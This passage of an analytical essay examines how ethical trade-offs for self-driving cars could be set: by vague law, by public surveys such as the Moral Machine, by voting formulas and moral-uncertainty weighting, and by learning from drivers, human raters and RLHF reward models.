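Leon Sütfeld, Joshua Bronson and Kirchmair argue in *Automated Vehicle Regulation Needs to Speak to Code, not to Humans* (2025) that even a clear legal principle may not be precise enough to program. They describe three traffic scenarios in which ethical, legal and practical claims conflict, and analyse what German and EU rules would require a car to do in each. They find the rules incomplete and exceptionally vague. Legislators wrote them for human readers, who can interpret abstract words, but a car's planning software needs numbers and exact logical conditions. The rules also ignore that a car perceives its surroundings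 imperfectly and can predict only probabilities.

The requirement to give human life the highest priority is hard to turn into an algorithm. Von Ungern-Sternberg asks whether a 50 per cent chance of a very serious injury, such as brain damage, is worse than a 10 per cent chance of killing somebody. For a car that has to choose between two paths with these risks, an engineer could translate the requirement in at least three ways.

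| Meaning of "highest priority" | Score for a 10% risk of death | Score for a 50% risk of brain damage | Path chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any risk of death outranks any injury | Not needed | Not needed | Risk of brain damage |
| Death counts 10 times as much as brain damage | 1.0 | 0.5 | Risk of brain damage |
| Death counts 3 times as much as brain damage | 0.3 | 0.5 | Risk of death |

With weights, the choice changes when death counts five times as much as brain damage, but the statute doesn't specify a figure. The first translation would have the car accept the certainty of brain damage to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death, even though it may look most faithful to the law. The third still ranks death as the worst harm, but it might seem to give life too little priority.

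The rule against giving people outside the car lower priority than its occupants is easier to express as a weight. It suggests that an occupant's weight shouldn't be higher than anyone else's, but it doesn't set a lower limit. In the earlier crash with three paths, an occupant's weight of 0.5 kept the car in its lane, while weights of 1 and 2 both sent it to the right. The decree appears to allow 0.5 and 1, although they put different people in danger. It forbids 2, but an inspector couldn't tell from this crash alone whether the manufacturer had used 1 or 2.

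Two of the EU's requirements may conflict once engineers turn them into code. The car must not weigh people by personal characteristics, but its strategy for avoiding collisions should take their vulnerability into account. A frail 80-year-old is more likely to die in a collision than a healthy adult. An engineer who includes this in the harm estimate could be respecting the older person's vulnerability or illegally weighing their age. Perhaps "vulnerability" only distinguishes people on foot or bicycles from people in vehicles, which would avoid the conflict. But engineers need to know which meaning applies before they choose the inputs.

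Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that the existing rules don't guide or limit automated cars in any meaningful way, which seems too strong. A planner that gave extra weight to young people would clearly break the German and EU rules, and so would one that openly put its passengers first. But they are right that, within those limits, somebody has to interpret the law and choose the numbers, and if regulators don't, manufacturers will. They think decisions that affect public safety so much shouldn't be left to private companies.

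Kirchmair proposes putting numbers in the law. A parliament could state how much a death counts relative to a serious injury, how certain a car must be before it swerves, and how much the number of people matters. Designers could then follow the law much more closely without substituting their own values. But legislators would have to openly set the trade-offs that the German Act leaves unstated, and they couldn't find the right figures in existing law.

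## Asking the public, and combining moral views by formula

If existing law doesn't contain the right figures, a government could ask the people who will share the road with the cars. A survey can collect millions of opinions, and a formula can combine them to choose a car's path, so that no engineer or minister seems to have imposed a view. The largest attempt so far is the Moral Machine, the online survey that Harris attacked.

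### The Moral Machine

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and several other universities launched the survey as a game in June 2016. Anyone could play, so the participants were not a selected sample. Players could share their results with friends, which helped the site spread. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports that more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions.

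Each player saw pictures of a self-driving car whose brakes had failed, and had to click on one of two outcomes. If the car stayed on course, it would kill one group of up to five characters, and if it swerved, it would kill another. The characters included babies, pregnant women, doctors, criminals and pets. A session had 13 of these choices. The researchers varied nine factors, often several at once, and used statistics to separate their effects. For each factor, they calculated how much more likely players were to spare one kind of character than the other. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024) list the results in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*.

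| Players tended to spare | Difference in the probability of being spared |
|---|---|
| People over pets | 0.58 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 |
| Young people over old people | 0.49 |
| People crossing legally over jaywalkers | 0.35 |
| People of higher status over people of lower status | 0.35 |
| Fit people over unfit people | 0.16 |
| Women over men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 |
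| Whoever would live if the car stayed on course | 0.06 |

A difference of 0.49 means that players choosing between a young group and an old one spared the young about three times in four, not that they valued a young life three times as much as an old one. If every player thought a child's life was worth 1 per cent more than a pensioner's, they would all spare the child every time, and the difference would be 1. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, warn against the same mistake in a system that used survey answers to set priorities among kidney patients. A planner's cost function needs weights, and an engineer can't get them from a table of how often people chose each side.

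The preferences also varied by region. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters by the similarity of their answers. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America along with France and some territories with French influence. Players in the Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. Players in the Southern cluster had a weaker preference for sparing people over pets and a stronger preference for sparing women and fit people. Players in countries with more economic inequality were more inclined to spare people of high status, while players in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers.

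A worldwide average depends on who played. One country supplied 448,125 of the respondents in the cluster analysis and another supplied 101. Anyone programming cars from these data would have to decide whether to count every player equally, count every country equally, or count only the people who live where the car will drive.

Awad and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The players were self-selected and probably more interested in technology than most people. The game also left no uncertainty about who each character was or who would die. However, nearly half a million players filled in a questionnaire about themselves, and none of the six characteristics it covered, including age, income and religious views, reversed any of the nine preferences. A more representative sample might change the sizes of these preferences but probably wouldn't reverse many of them.

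The researchers don't think policymakers should just do what the players chose. They point out that the preference for the young clashes with the German commission's ban on distinguishing people by age, and they advise governments that keep such a ban to prepare for an outcry when a car kills a child. Three of them, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, defend such polls in *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem* by arguing that even a perfect set of moral rules would save nobody if people disliked it so much that they refused to use the cars. They take no position on whether governments should follow public opinion or try to change it. Their argument is a good reason to find out what people think, but they treat public opinion as a fact to plan around, so somebody else still has to decide what the plan should be.

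### An option to treat people equally

The game gave players no way to say that the car should ignore age or sex. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) suspected that this had produced some of the results. In their first study, they asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how cars should be programmed, one factor at a time. Some had to choose which of two kinds of person the car should kill. The rest could also say that the car should treat both equally.

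One possible problem was that the equal option was the only one that didn't mention killing. Bigman and Gray therefore ran a second study, with 843 Americans, in which the third option said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. The table combines Bigman and Gray's published figures with those that Paulo and colleagues take from the study's supplement.

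| Choice | Forced to pick a side | Chose "equal", first study | Chose "equal", second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women or men | 87.7% saved women | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| Young or old | 96.1% saved the young | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| More lives or fewer | 99.6% saved more | 39.7% | 17.9% |

The forced answers closely matched the Moral Machine's, but most people abandoned the preferences about sex and age when they didn't have to choose. Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the game had made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might have shown a racial bias, but that wouldn't mean anyone wanted cars to discriminate by race.

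The Moral Machine team replied in the same journal. They argued that "treat equally" sounds attractive partly because of its wording, and that it would be equally accurate to say the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They noted that the second study's more neutral wording had already reduced the share of "equal" answers by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. They also had unpublished data from 585,531 people who, after playing, had adjusted a set of sliders, one for each factor, and could put any slider in the middle to show that the factor shouldn't matter. Most put the sliders for sex, fitness and social status at or near the middle, but the preferences for people over pets, for more lives, for the young and for people crossing legally remained strong.

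The sliders may understate support for equality, though, because each one started at a position estimated from the player's earlier choices, and Paulo and colleagues suggest that people may have been reluctant to contradict themselves. Neither method is obviously right. If 96 per cent of people would save the young when forced to choose, but 61 or 77 per cent would rather ignore age when allowed to, a government that wants to follow public opinion has to decide which question to ask.

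Researchers disagree about how many people prefer to save more lives. Paulo and Kirchmair (2025), in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, treat most people's wish to protect the larger group as perhaps their most important finding. They cite Bigman and Gray's second study, in which, they say, 81.6 per cent preferred to save more lives and 17.9 per cent chose equal treatment. Hölzer thinks they misread the supplement and reversed the two figures.

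Hölzer is probably wrong about this. On Paulo and Kirchmair's reading, support for equal treatment fell by about 22 points between the first study and the second, which fits the falls the Moral Machine team found when comparing the same two tables. Hölzer's reading would mean that it rose by about 42 points, from 39.7 to 81.6 per cent. Bigman and Gray wrote that their second study departed substantially from the first only on jaywalkers, where 53.1 per cent now preferred to spare the people who obeyed the law. They are very unlikely to have overlooked a large majority changing sides on the number of lives.

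### What "equal" would make the car do

An engineer couldn't program "treat them equally" without specifying it further. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people want impartiality, meaning that personal characteristics shouldn't influence the decision. This only rules out certain reasons for choosing a path. If a woman is in front of the car and a man is beside it, the car could be impartial by always staying on course, picking at random, or alternating between the two from one crash to the next.

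They tested these three rules on 102 people. Each person saw nine versions of a dilemma and could save one character, save the other, or have the car follow the impartial rule on offer. When that rule was staying on course, 76 per cent chose it, compared with 67 per cent for random choice and 61 per cent for alternating. About 90 per cent chose an impartial rule when the characters were a man and a woman, and 74 per cent when they were a doctor and a homeless person, but only 41 per cent when they were a child and an elderly person. The sample was small, and the figure for age is well below Bigman and Gray's, but the results suggest that some people who like the idea of equal treatment like it less once they know what the car would do.

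The ambiguity is greater when the groups differ in size. Taurek thought that treating one person and five as equals meant tossing a coin between them, whereas Parfit thought it meant counting each person once and therefore saving the five. Someone who ticked "equal" could have meant either of these, or that the car should stay in its lane, and the percentages don't distinguish these views.

### Whether the law shapes the answers

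If a government polls people before writing a law, their answers may reflect what they think the law already is. Huang tested this on 952 American adults in 2019, in *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine*. They read about a driverless car, steered by a system called Charlie, that swerves to avoid a falling tree and is then heading for two cyclists. Charlie could stay on course and seriously injure both cyclists, but instead it swerves again into a ditch, seriously injuring the car's passenger.

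Everyone read the same story except for one sentence, which Huang assigned at random. Some read that the law required the car to prioritise its own passengers, some that the law required it to minimise casualties without favouring its passengers, and some that the law didn't address the matter. They then judged Charlie's decision.

| What people read about the law | Morally prohibited | Morally permissible | Morally required |
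|---|---|---|---|
| Protect passengers first | 16.4% | 53.1% | 30.6% |
| Minimise casualties | 9.1% | 45.9% | 45.0% |
| No law on the matter | 8.1% | 57.1% | 34.8% |

Huang asked what was morally required, not what was legal, but a sentence about the law still moved 14 per cent of the answers into or out of the "morally required" category. He suggests that this could create a feedback loop. If a legislature requires cars to minimise casualties, more people may come to believe that cars morally ought to do so, and a later poll will then seem to confirm the legislature's choice. A law requiring cars to protect passengers may likewise shift the next poll towards protecting passengers.

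The effect was moderate, and "permissible" was the most common answer whichever version people read. Some may have guessed what Huang was testing, because they had to answer a question about the law before they learned Charlie's decision. But Huang had invented the law for a story set in the future, and a real law that had been in force for years might influence people more.

### Turning answers into a vote

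Noothigattu and colleagues went further than measuring opinion and built a system that uses it to choose. They worked with some of the Moral Machine's creators and used an early part of its data, 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 people. The system has four steps:

1. Ask each voter to compare pairs of crash outcomes, each described by features such as the number of victims and their age, sex and health.
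2. Use the answers to build a model of each voter, which can predict how that person would compare outcomes they have never seen.
3. Combine all these models into one model of the whole society.
4. When a car faces a dilemma, use the combined model to predict how people would rank the available outcomes, apply a voting rule, and take the path that wins.

Noothigattu and colleagues would use the last step only if the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle it.

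The models give each outcome *x* an average score, μ*ₓ*, which depends on its features. People aren't perfectly consistent, so each time the model predicts a choice it adds some random variation to both scores, and the higher one wins. In the version that Noothigattu and colleagues use, the probability that a voter prefers outcome *a* to outcome *b* is

$$P(a \text{ over } b)=\Phi(\mu_a-\mu_b)$$

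where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the curve that converts a distance from the average into a probability. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. If *a* is ahead by 0.67, it is about 75 per cent, and if *a* is ahead by 2, it is about 98 per cent.

Voting rules often pick different winners. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, with this model, the outcome with the highest average score wins or ties for first place under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never penalises an option for gaining support. Most familiar rules meet these conditions, so nobody has to choose among them, and the car only has to find the outcome with the highest average score. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends this result. With the usual models, the same option wins if "better" means that a majority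 prefers it.

The theorem removes one value judgement, the choice among ordinary voting rules, but it applies only after the third step has merged everyone into a single model, and that step involves a value judgement too. One natural way to merge the voters is to average their scores. Suppose two voters put right ahead of left by 0.5 and a third puts left ahead of right by 2. On average, left is ahead by about 0.33, so the car goes left, although two of the three voters prefer right. The third voter has more influence because her gap is larger, and in this kind of model a large gap means someone answers very consistently. She may feel more strongly than the others, or she may just be following a simple rule. A designer who thinks each person should have one vote would reject this average, while one who thinks firm convictions deserve more weight might accept it.

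The first step also involves choices, because the researchers decide which features to describe. The Moral Machine's data include age, fitness and social status, and the law in Germany and the rest of the European Union forbids cars to weigh people by such characteristics. An engineer could remove them from the model to comply, but would then be overruling the voters.

Noothigattu and colleagues cite an argument that combining many people's views may produce a morally better system than any one person's, because individual mistakes cancel out. This is plausible if the mistakes are independent. If one voter undervalues cyclists and another undervalues drivers, the average may be about right. But if nearly everyone undervalues homeless people, polling more voters only measures that prejudice more precisely. To tell a prejudice from a sound preference, somebody has to judge the answers by a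 standard from outside the poll.

### Three voters and no winner

Suppose the three designers from the earlier example vote on whether the car should stay, go left or go right. The one who counts expected deaths ranks the paths right, stay, left, because the totals are 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The one who follows maximin ranks them left, right, stay, because the highest risks to any one person are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. The third doesn't want to redirect harm, so she ranks staying first. If the car must redirect harm, we can assume she prefers left, where each bystander's risk is lower, so her full ranking is stay, left, right.

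| Vote | Supporters of the first path | Supporters of the second path | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right against stay | Expected deaths, maximin | No redirection | Right, 2 to 1 |
| Stay against left | Expected deaths, no redirection | Maximin | Stay, 2 to 1 |
| Left against right | Maximin, no redirection | Expected deaths | Left, 2 to 1 |

A majority prefers right to stay, stay to left, and left to right. Each designer has a consistent ranking, but the group's preferences form a cycle, so whichever path the car takes, two of the three designers would prefer the same alternative. They could hold a knockout vote, but whoever set the order could then choose the path. If right faces stay first, right wins and then loses to left. If stay faces left first, stay wins and then loses to right.

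The system that Noothigattu and colleagues propose would hide this circle by turning it into a three-way tie. If every designer gave 1 to her first choice, 0 to her second and −1 to her third, each path would average zero, and the engineers would have to decide how to break the tie.

Perhaps a cleverer voting rule could avoid the problem. In 1951, the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that there are limits to how clever it can be. If there are at least three options and at least two voters, no method of combining the voters' rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

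- It accepts any rankings the voters may have, and always produces a group ranking without circles.
- If every voter prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- No single voter's ranking always prevails.

Majority voting fails the first condition, as the designers found. Another common method, the Borda count, fails the third. With three options, it gives each voter's first choice 2 points, the second 1 and the last none. Suppose three voters rank the paths right, stay, left and two rank them stay, left, right. Right gets 6 points, stay gets 7 and left gets 2, so the car stays. Now suppose a lorry blocks the left lane, leaving only right and stay. The voters prefer right to stay by 3 to 2, so the car goes right. Removing left changed the car's choice from stay to right, even though every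 voter ranked left below stay and none changed their mind about right and stay.

Voting can still be useful despite Arrow's theorem, and its results need not be arbitrary. Often most people agree, as they would about saving people rather than pets, and then any sensible method gives the same answer. A designer can also escape the theorem by giving up one of its conditions, or by using more information than rankings contain, such as how much better each voter thinks one path is than another. But the conditions all look reasonable, so deciding which to give up is a value judgement about what makes a group decision fair. Using strength of preference requires a way to compare how strongly different people feel. *Classes of Aggregation Rules* leaves open the related problem of how to stop voters from manipulating the result, for instance by exaggerating.

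### Public opinion, moral theory and human rights

Paulo and Kirchmair don't want public opinion to decide by itself. They start from a method with the cumbersome name of Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice, which the philosophers Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane published in 2021. It adapts an idea from Rawls, who thought people could justify moral principles by testing them against their judgements about particular cases and revising each in the light of the other. As Hölzer describes it, Paulo and Kirchmair's version works roughly like this:

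1. Collect the public's preferences, leaving out those that come from badly designed studies or obvious bias.
2. Work out what the main moral theories imply for the same case.
3. Favour a policy more strongly the better it fits both the preferences and the theories.
4. If the result is unclear, let human rights break the tie.

Paulo and Kirchmair's example is whether a car should spare the young. The Moral Machine's players strongly preferred this, but 61.1 per cent of the people in Bigman and Gray's second study preferred to ignore age. Moral theories also disagree. Kantians reject any distinction based on personal features, while utilitarians may favour the young because they have more years to live. Paulo and Kirchmair therefore turn to the human right to equality, which in most jurisdictions includes a ban on age discrimination, and conclude that the car should ignore age.

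The method improves on a simple poll because it can reject a popular prejudice and makes a government set out its reasons in a form that people can challenge. But each step requires judgement. Somebody has to decide which studies are good enough, which theories are serious candidates, and how unclear a result must be before human rights are considered. Hölzer objects that Paulo and Kirchmair barely specify how to balance preferences against theories. He also suspects that human rights may not be an independent source of guidance, since a Kantian had already objected to age discrimination for much the same reason.

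The tie-breaker works well for age because human rights law has a clear rule about discrimination. It is less helpful when a car can save five people only by swerving into one. Most people want to save the larger group, and utilitarians agree, but many deontologists object to killing a bystander. If that counts as a tie, human rights may not break it, because Kirchmair himself concluded that the European Convention's right to life neither requires nor forbids saving the larger group. Someone would then have to judge whether a large public majority outweighs the deontologists' objection.

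Paulo and Kirchmair's final recommendations have the same difficulty. Paulo and Kirchmair want cars to reduce risk, put humans first, disregard personal characteristics, save the greatest number, respect traffic rules, and limit active interference and deliberate killing as much as possible. In the case of the five and the one, saving the greatest number conflicts with limiting active interference. They emphasise the public's preference for saving the larger group, while Hölzer starts from the same list and concludes that the car should brake.

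### Giving probabilities to moral theories

A designer who has given up on getting different people to agree may know every risk in a crash and still not know whether the utilitarians or the deontologists are right. Some philosophers think she should treat this moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. She could give each moral theory a probability. For each path the car could take, she would multiply each theory's probability by how wrong its supporters think that path is, then add up the results and choose the path with the lowest total. Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim applied this approach to self-driving cars in *Autonomous Vehicles and Moral Uncertainty* (2017).

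Weighing the theories has some appeal because it lets a designer take into account how much is at stake according to each. If she is 60 per cent confident in utilitarianism and follows it every time, she ignores a 40 per cent chance that she is doing something terrible to save very little.

To do this, the designer needs to put the theories on a common scale. Suppose she gives utilitarianism a probability of 0.6 and a deontological theory 0.4. The utilitarian measures the wrongness of a path by its expected deaths. The deontologist thinks staying is not wrong, going left is wrong, and going right is twice as wrong as going left. The designer first writes these judgements as 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and then as 0, 1 and 2, which doesn't change the theory.

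| Path | Utilitarian score | Deontological score, first scale | Total | Deontological score, second scale | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.8 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Left | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Right | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 2 | 1.16 |

On the first scale, going right has the lowest total, since 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44. On the second, staying does. The deontologist would accept either column and has no reason to prefer one, because going right is twice as wrong as going left in both. But the designer has to add the deontologist's numbers to the utilitarian's, and the choice changes once she multiplies the deontologist's first column by more than 1.5. To choose a scale, the designer must decide how many expected deaths are as bad as redirecting harm onto a bystander, which is much the same question that divided the two theories.

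Some deontologists would refuse to assign any finite number to the wrongness of redirecting harm. If the designer represents an absolute ban on redirecting harm as infinitely wrong to break, the car will always stay on course, even if she thinks the ban has only a one in a million chance of being correct.

One proposed solution is to rescale each theory's scores so that its best option gets 0 and its worst gets 1. This seems fair because it gives every theory the same range, but, as with the Borda count, adding an option that nobody would choose can change the result. In the example, staying scores 0.30 after rescaling, going right 0.40 and going left 0.80, so the car stays. Suppose the planner then finds a fourth path, on which the car would save its occupant by using a bystander as a cushion. The utilitarian thinks this is as bad as going left, and the deontologist thinks it is ten times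 as bad as going left. Rescaling her scores to fit this new worst option shrinks the gap in them between staying and going right. Staying still scores 0.30, but the score for going right falls to 0.08, so the car goes right.

The designer could avoid scales by giving each theory votes in proportion to its probability. If she thought the three rules in the earlier example equally likely to be right, she would face on her own the same circle that the three designers faced as a group.

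She would also need a source for the probabilities. A perception module's figure of 0.6 for a pedestrian can be tested by checking how often such shapes turn out to be people, but there is no similar test for the probability that utilitarianism is true. With the first scale, the car steers right only if the designer thinks utilitarianism is more than 50 per cent likely, and with the second, the threshold is about 91 per cent. She could take the figure from a survey of philosophers or the public, but she would then need a reason to think that a theory's popularity is a good guide to its truth.

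## Learning the answer from drivers and human raters

A designer who doesn't want to choose a theory, a formula or a poll could have the car learn from people instead. Tesla does this for ordinary driving. In an October 2025 talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, the head of its AI team, Ashok Elluswamy, said Tesla used to build its software from separate modules but found that "codifying human values is really difficult". In a later post, quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, he wrote that self-driving cars constantly face "mini-trolley problems" and that by training on human data they "learn values that are aligned with what humans value".

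In one of his mild examples, a car on a two-way road could avoid a puddle by briefly using the empty oncoming lane. To write a cost function for this choice, engineers would need one figure for the unpleasantness of the puddle and another for the risk of the oncoming lane. A person can see straight away that it's fine to go round. If software can learn such judgements from examples, perhaps nobody has to write any values into it.

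### Copying human drivers

Tesla's network takes in raw video from seven or eight cameras, along with the route and the car's speed, and produces the next steering and acceleration commands. Training by imitation works roughly like this:

1. Record what the cameras saw and what the driver did next.
2. Give the network the recording and have it predict the driver's path.
3. Measure how far the prediction was from the real path.
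4. Adjust the network slightly to reduce the error, and repeat with a great many recordings.

The engineers instruct the network to reduce the error. They don't write a rule that ranks a cyclist's safety above a driver's time, but the network learns a priority of this kind because drivers reveal one whenever they decide how much room to leave a cyclist.

Suppose ten drivers overtake a cyclist on similar roads. Six leave a gap of 1 metre and four leave 2 metres. The gap a simple network learns from these drivers depends on which recordings the engineers keep and how they measure error.

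| Recordings used | Error that training minimises | Gap the car learns |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | Average squared error | 1.4 m |
| All ten | Average absolute error | 1 m |
| Only gaps of at least 1.5 m | Either | 2 m |

Real networks can learn different gaps for different situations, so the effect is rarely this simple. But an engineer could choose squared error for mathematical convenience without realising that the choice gives cyclists another 40 centimetres of room.

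Companies have to be selective about recordings. Tesla's cars generate the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, which is more than the company can store, so it uses automatic triggers to pick out useful clips, including some in which the driver did something the network hadn't predicted. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model that the chipmaker NVIDIA trained on 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries. For part of the training, people remove any short clips that show illegal or unsafe driving, then label the rest with the reasons for the driver's decision.

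Hardly anyone would want a car to copy dangerous drivers, but once people remove the driving they disapprove of from the training data, the network is no longer learning simply from what humans do. Drivers also don't always act on their values. Someone who squeezes past a cyclist because she is late may agree that she shouldn't have.

Imitating human drivers helps least with moral trade-offs. Few recordings will show a driver choosing which of several people to endanger, and those that do will mostly show a startled reaction. The network will still produce a path by extrapolating from ordinary driving, but its engineers may not know what that path will be until they test it.

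### Grading the car's driving

Elluswamy acknowledged that a network can copy recorded drivers very well and still drive badly, so companies also grade what their software does. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company once relied heavily on recordings of human drivers, but its cars have now driven far more miles by themselves. Waymo trains its software in simulation with rewards and penalties. A separate model, the Critic, flags poor driving on real roads, and Waymo generates better alternatives to train on.

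Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) recommends letting the data, "rather than brittle human priors", determine what is relevant. But the company also tunes the Critic to look for particular faults, such as breaking traffic laws or braking uncomfortably. Another layer of software checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. Waymo's head of onboard software says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that relying on a single end-to-end system introduces risks. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* suggests that both sides exaggerate their differences, since Waymo also trains its network end to end.

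Both companies need some standard of good driving. Elluswamy showed an old clip in which a Tesla had passed "maybe a bit too close to the pedestrian", a judgment somebody had to make, and then a simulation in which a newer network moved over sooner.

Waymo's posts don't give the Critic's standards in figures, but a Waymo research dataset shows what such standards can look like. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,021 clips of situations that make up less than 0.03 per cent of driving, such as a cyclist losing control nearby. For some of the clips, trained raters graded three possible paths. Each path started with 10 points and lost 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency.

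"Safety" covers near misses as well as collisions. So a path that narrowly misses a pedestrian but is otherwise perfect would get 8 points, the same as one that brakes needlessly and makes slow progress, though many people would consider the near miss much worse. Raters may deduct more when a path has several faults, but that would lower the score of the cautious path, which has two.

These scores can also shape how a car drives. One outside team used them as the reward when training its model, Poutine, which then scored 7.99, the highest of the models that Xu and colleagues describe in detail. Another team rewarded closeness to the recorded path, and its model scored 7.56, although the two teams also used different training data. A third model, WayNet, was among the best at matching the recorded paths but received much lower scores from the raters than most of the others. Copying drivers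 and satisfying raters are different aims, and engineers have to decide how much each should count.

NVIDIA's model also goes through a stage of reinforcement learning. Part of its reward depends on the quality of the path:

$$r_{\text{traj}}=\lambda_{\text{L2}}\lVert x_{\text{pred}}-x_{\text{expert}}\rVert^2+\lambda_{\text{coll}}\,\mathbb{I}[\text{collision}]+\lambda_{\text{jerk}}\,J$$

The first term measures how far the path is from an expert driver's. The second is 1 if the path leads to a collision and 0 otherwise. The third measures how jerky the path is. All three count against the path, and each λ is a weight.

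The collision penalty is the same whoever or whatever the car hits. If one path would hit five people and another would hit one, this part of the reward favours whichever is smoother and closer to the expert's path. NVIDIA presumably didn't intend to rank a smooth ride above four lives. A simple penalty is enough to teach a car to avoid collisions, which is nearly always what matters. But leaving the number of victims out of the formula has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero.

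The test used to judge a trained model matters too. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, NVIDIA's model averaged 0.50 kilometres between incidents, compared with 0.38 for a version that hadn't learned to explain its decisions. An incident meant leaving the road or coming too close to another road user. When the researchers excluded rear-end encounters, for which they didn't hold the car responsible, the figures were 0.87 and 0.86. The margins of error are wide, but how much the model improved seems to depend on whether a car should get credit for avoiding other people's mistakes.

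### A value for each life

Researchers can also put people in simulated crashes and record what they do. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) used headsets to put 105 people at the wheel of a car on a suburban road. Obstacles appeared out of the fog, usually one in each lane, though sometimes one lane was empty. The drivers could change lanes but not brake, so when both lanes were blocked they had to hit one of the obstacles. The 17 possible obstacles included objects, animals, people and groups. Drivers had 4 seconds to choose in some trials and 1 second in others.

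The researchers then tested whether a single scale could predict these choices. They gave each obstacle a value *v*, and leaving aside small adjustments for the lanes, the probability that a driver spares obstacle *i* and hits obstacle *j* is

$$P(\text{spare } i)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(v_i-v_j)}}$$

With 4 seconds to decide, a boy had a value of 2.76 and a man 2.12, which gives the boy a 65.5 per cent chance of being spared. The researchers compared this model with a more detailed one with a separate figure for every pair of obstacles, and a simpler one with a single value for each category.

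| Model | Correct predictions, 4 seconds | Correct predictions, 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| A figure for each of 153 pairs | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| A value for each obstacle | 91.6% | 80.8% |
| A value for each of five categories | 91.2% | 80.5% |

A single scale therefore predicted the choices slightly better than the detailed model. But the category model, which treats all individual people as equal, did almost as well. The high accuracy probably comes mostly from easy choices, such as sparing a person over an object, so it isn't good evidence for ranking people. The scale also put men slightly above women. But drivers with 4 seconds hit the man in four of the five trials that paired the two directly, though that is too few trials to show much.

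Time pressure made the choices much less consistent. When one lane was empty, drivers hit the only obstacle 2.8 per cent of the time with 4 seconds to choose and 12 per cent with 1 second. The range of values also shrank by half. A car trained on the one-second choices would distinguish less between a person and an object, even though the same drivers made both sets of choices. The researchers couldn't tell whether preferences had weakened or drivers had just pressed the wrong key more often. They conclude that under severe time pressure an algorithm's decision can be largely preferable to a human's.

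Before using these data in a car, engineers would have to decide which choices to copy. With 4 seconds, drivers were slightly reluctant to change lanes, which mattered when the obstacles had similar values. A deontologist might keep this reluctance because it fits her view that the car shouldn't redirect harm, while a utilitarian might remove it as a bias. The researchers also excluded three people who went against the model's predictions more than half the time. They may have been confused or not taking the task seriously, but they may also have had unusual values.

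Geoff Keeling, who had also criticised Leben's algorithm, objected to the whole approach. In a commentary, Keeling (2017) argued that how people choose in a crash doesn't establish how a car ought to choose. He also saw no reason to copy snap judgements, since designers have time to think, and suggested using one of the best moral theories instead.

Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2018), in *Response*, replied that people had chosen quite consistently when they had 4 seconds, and that nobody agrees on which moral theory is best. They said they had never proposed copying people without reflection, and that engineers could start with the fitted values, then change or remove some to comply with the law or a moral theory. This is a reasonable way to use the data, but whoever makes the changes is deciding which of people's preferences the car should follow. *How does the method change what we measure?*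 found that people made largely the same choices when they read about the dilemmas, so the headsets don't seem to be the problem.

### The Ethical Decision Head

A team from Stony Brook University tried to teach a program ethics from people's judgements about crashes. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, designed a small network that would take over from a car's normal software when braking couldn't prevent a collision. Their method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has four steps:

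1. Describe each crash with 40 numbers, such as the car's speed and how many pedestrians are on each path.
2. Show raters two possible responses and ask which is more ethically appropriate.
3. Use the answers to train a reward model, a program that scores how good a behaviour is.
4. Train the network to choose responses with high scores.

The reward model converts the difference between two scores into a probability using the same curve as the virtual-reality study. The network's training combined these scores, with a weight of 0.7, and a hand-written safety reward, with a weight of 0.3.

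The team wrote 200 scenarios and kept 40 for testing. Two raters from a college population, neither of whom had studied moral theory, supplied the comparisons. The network could hold its course, swerve left or swerve right. The team did not let it brake, although braking can make a collision less severe even when it can't prevent one.

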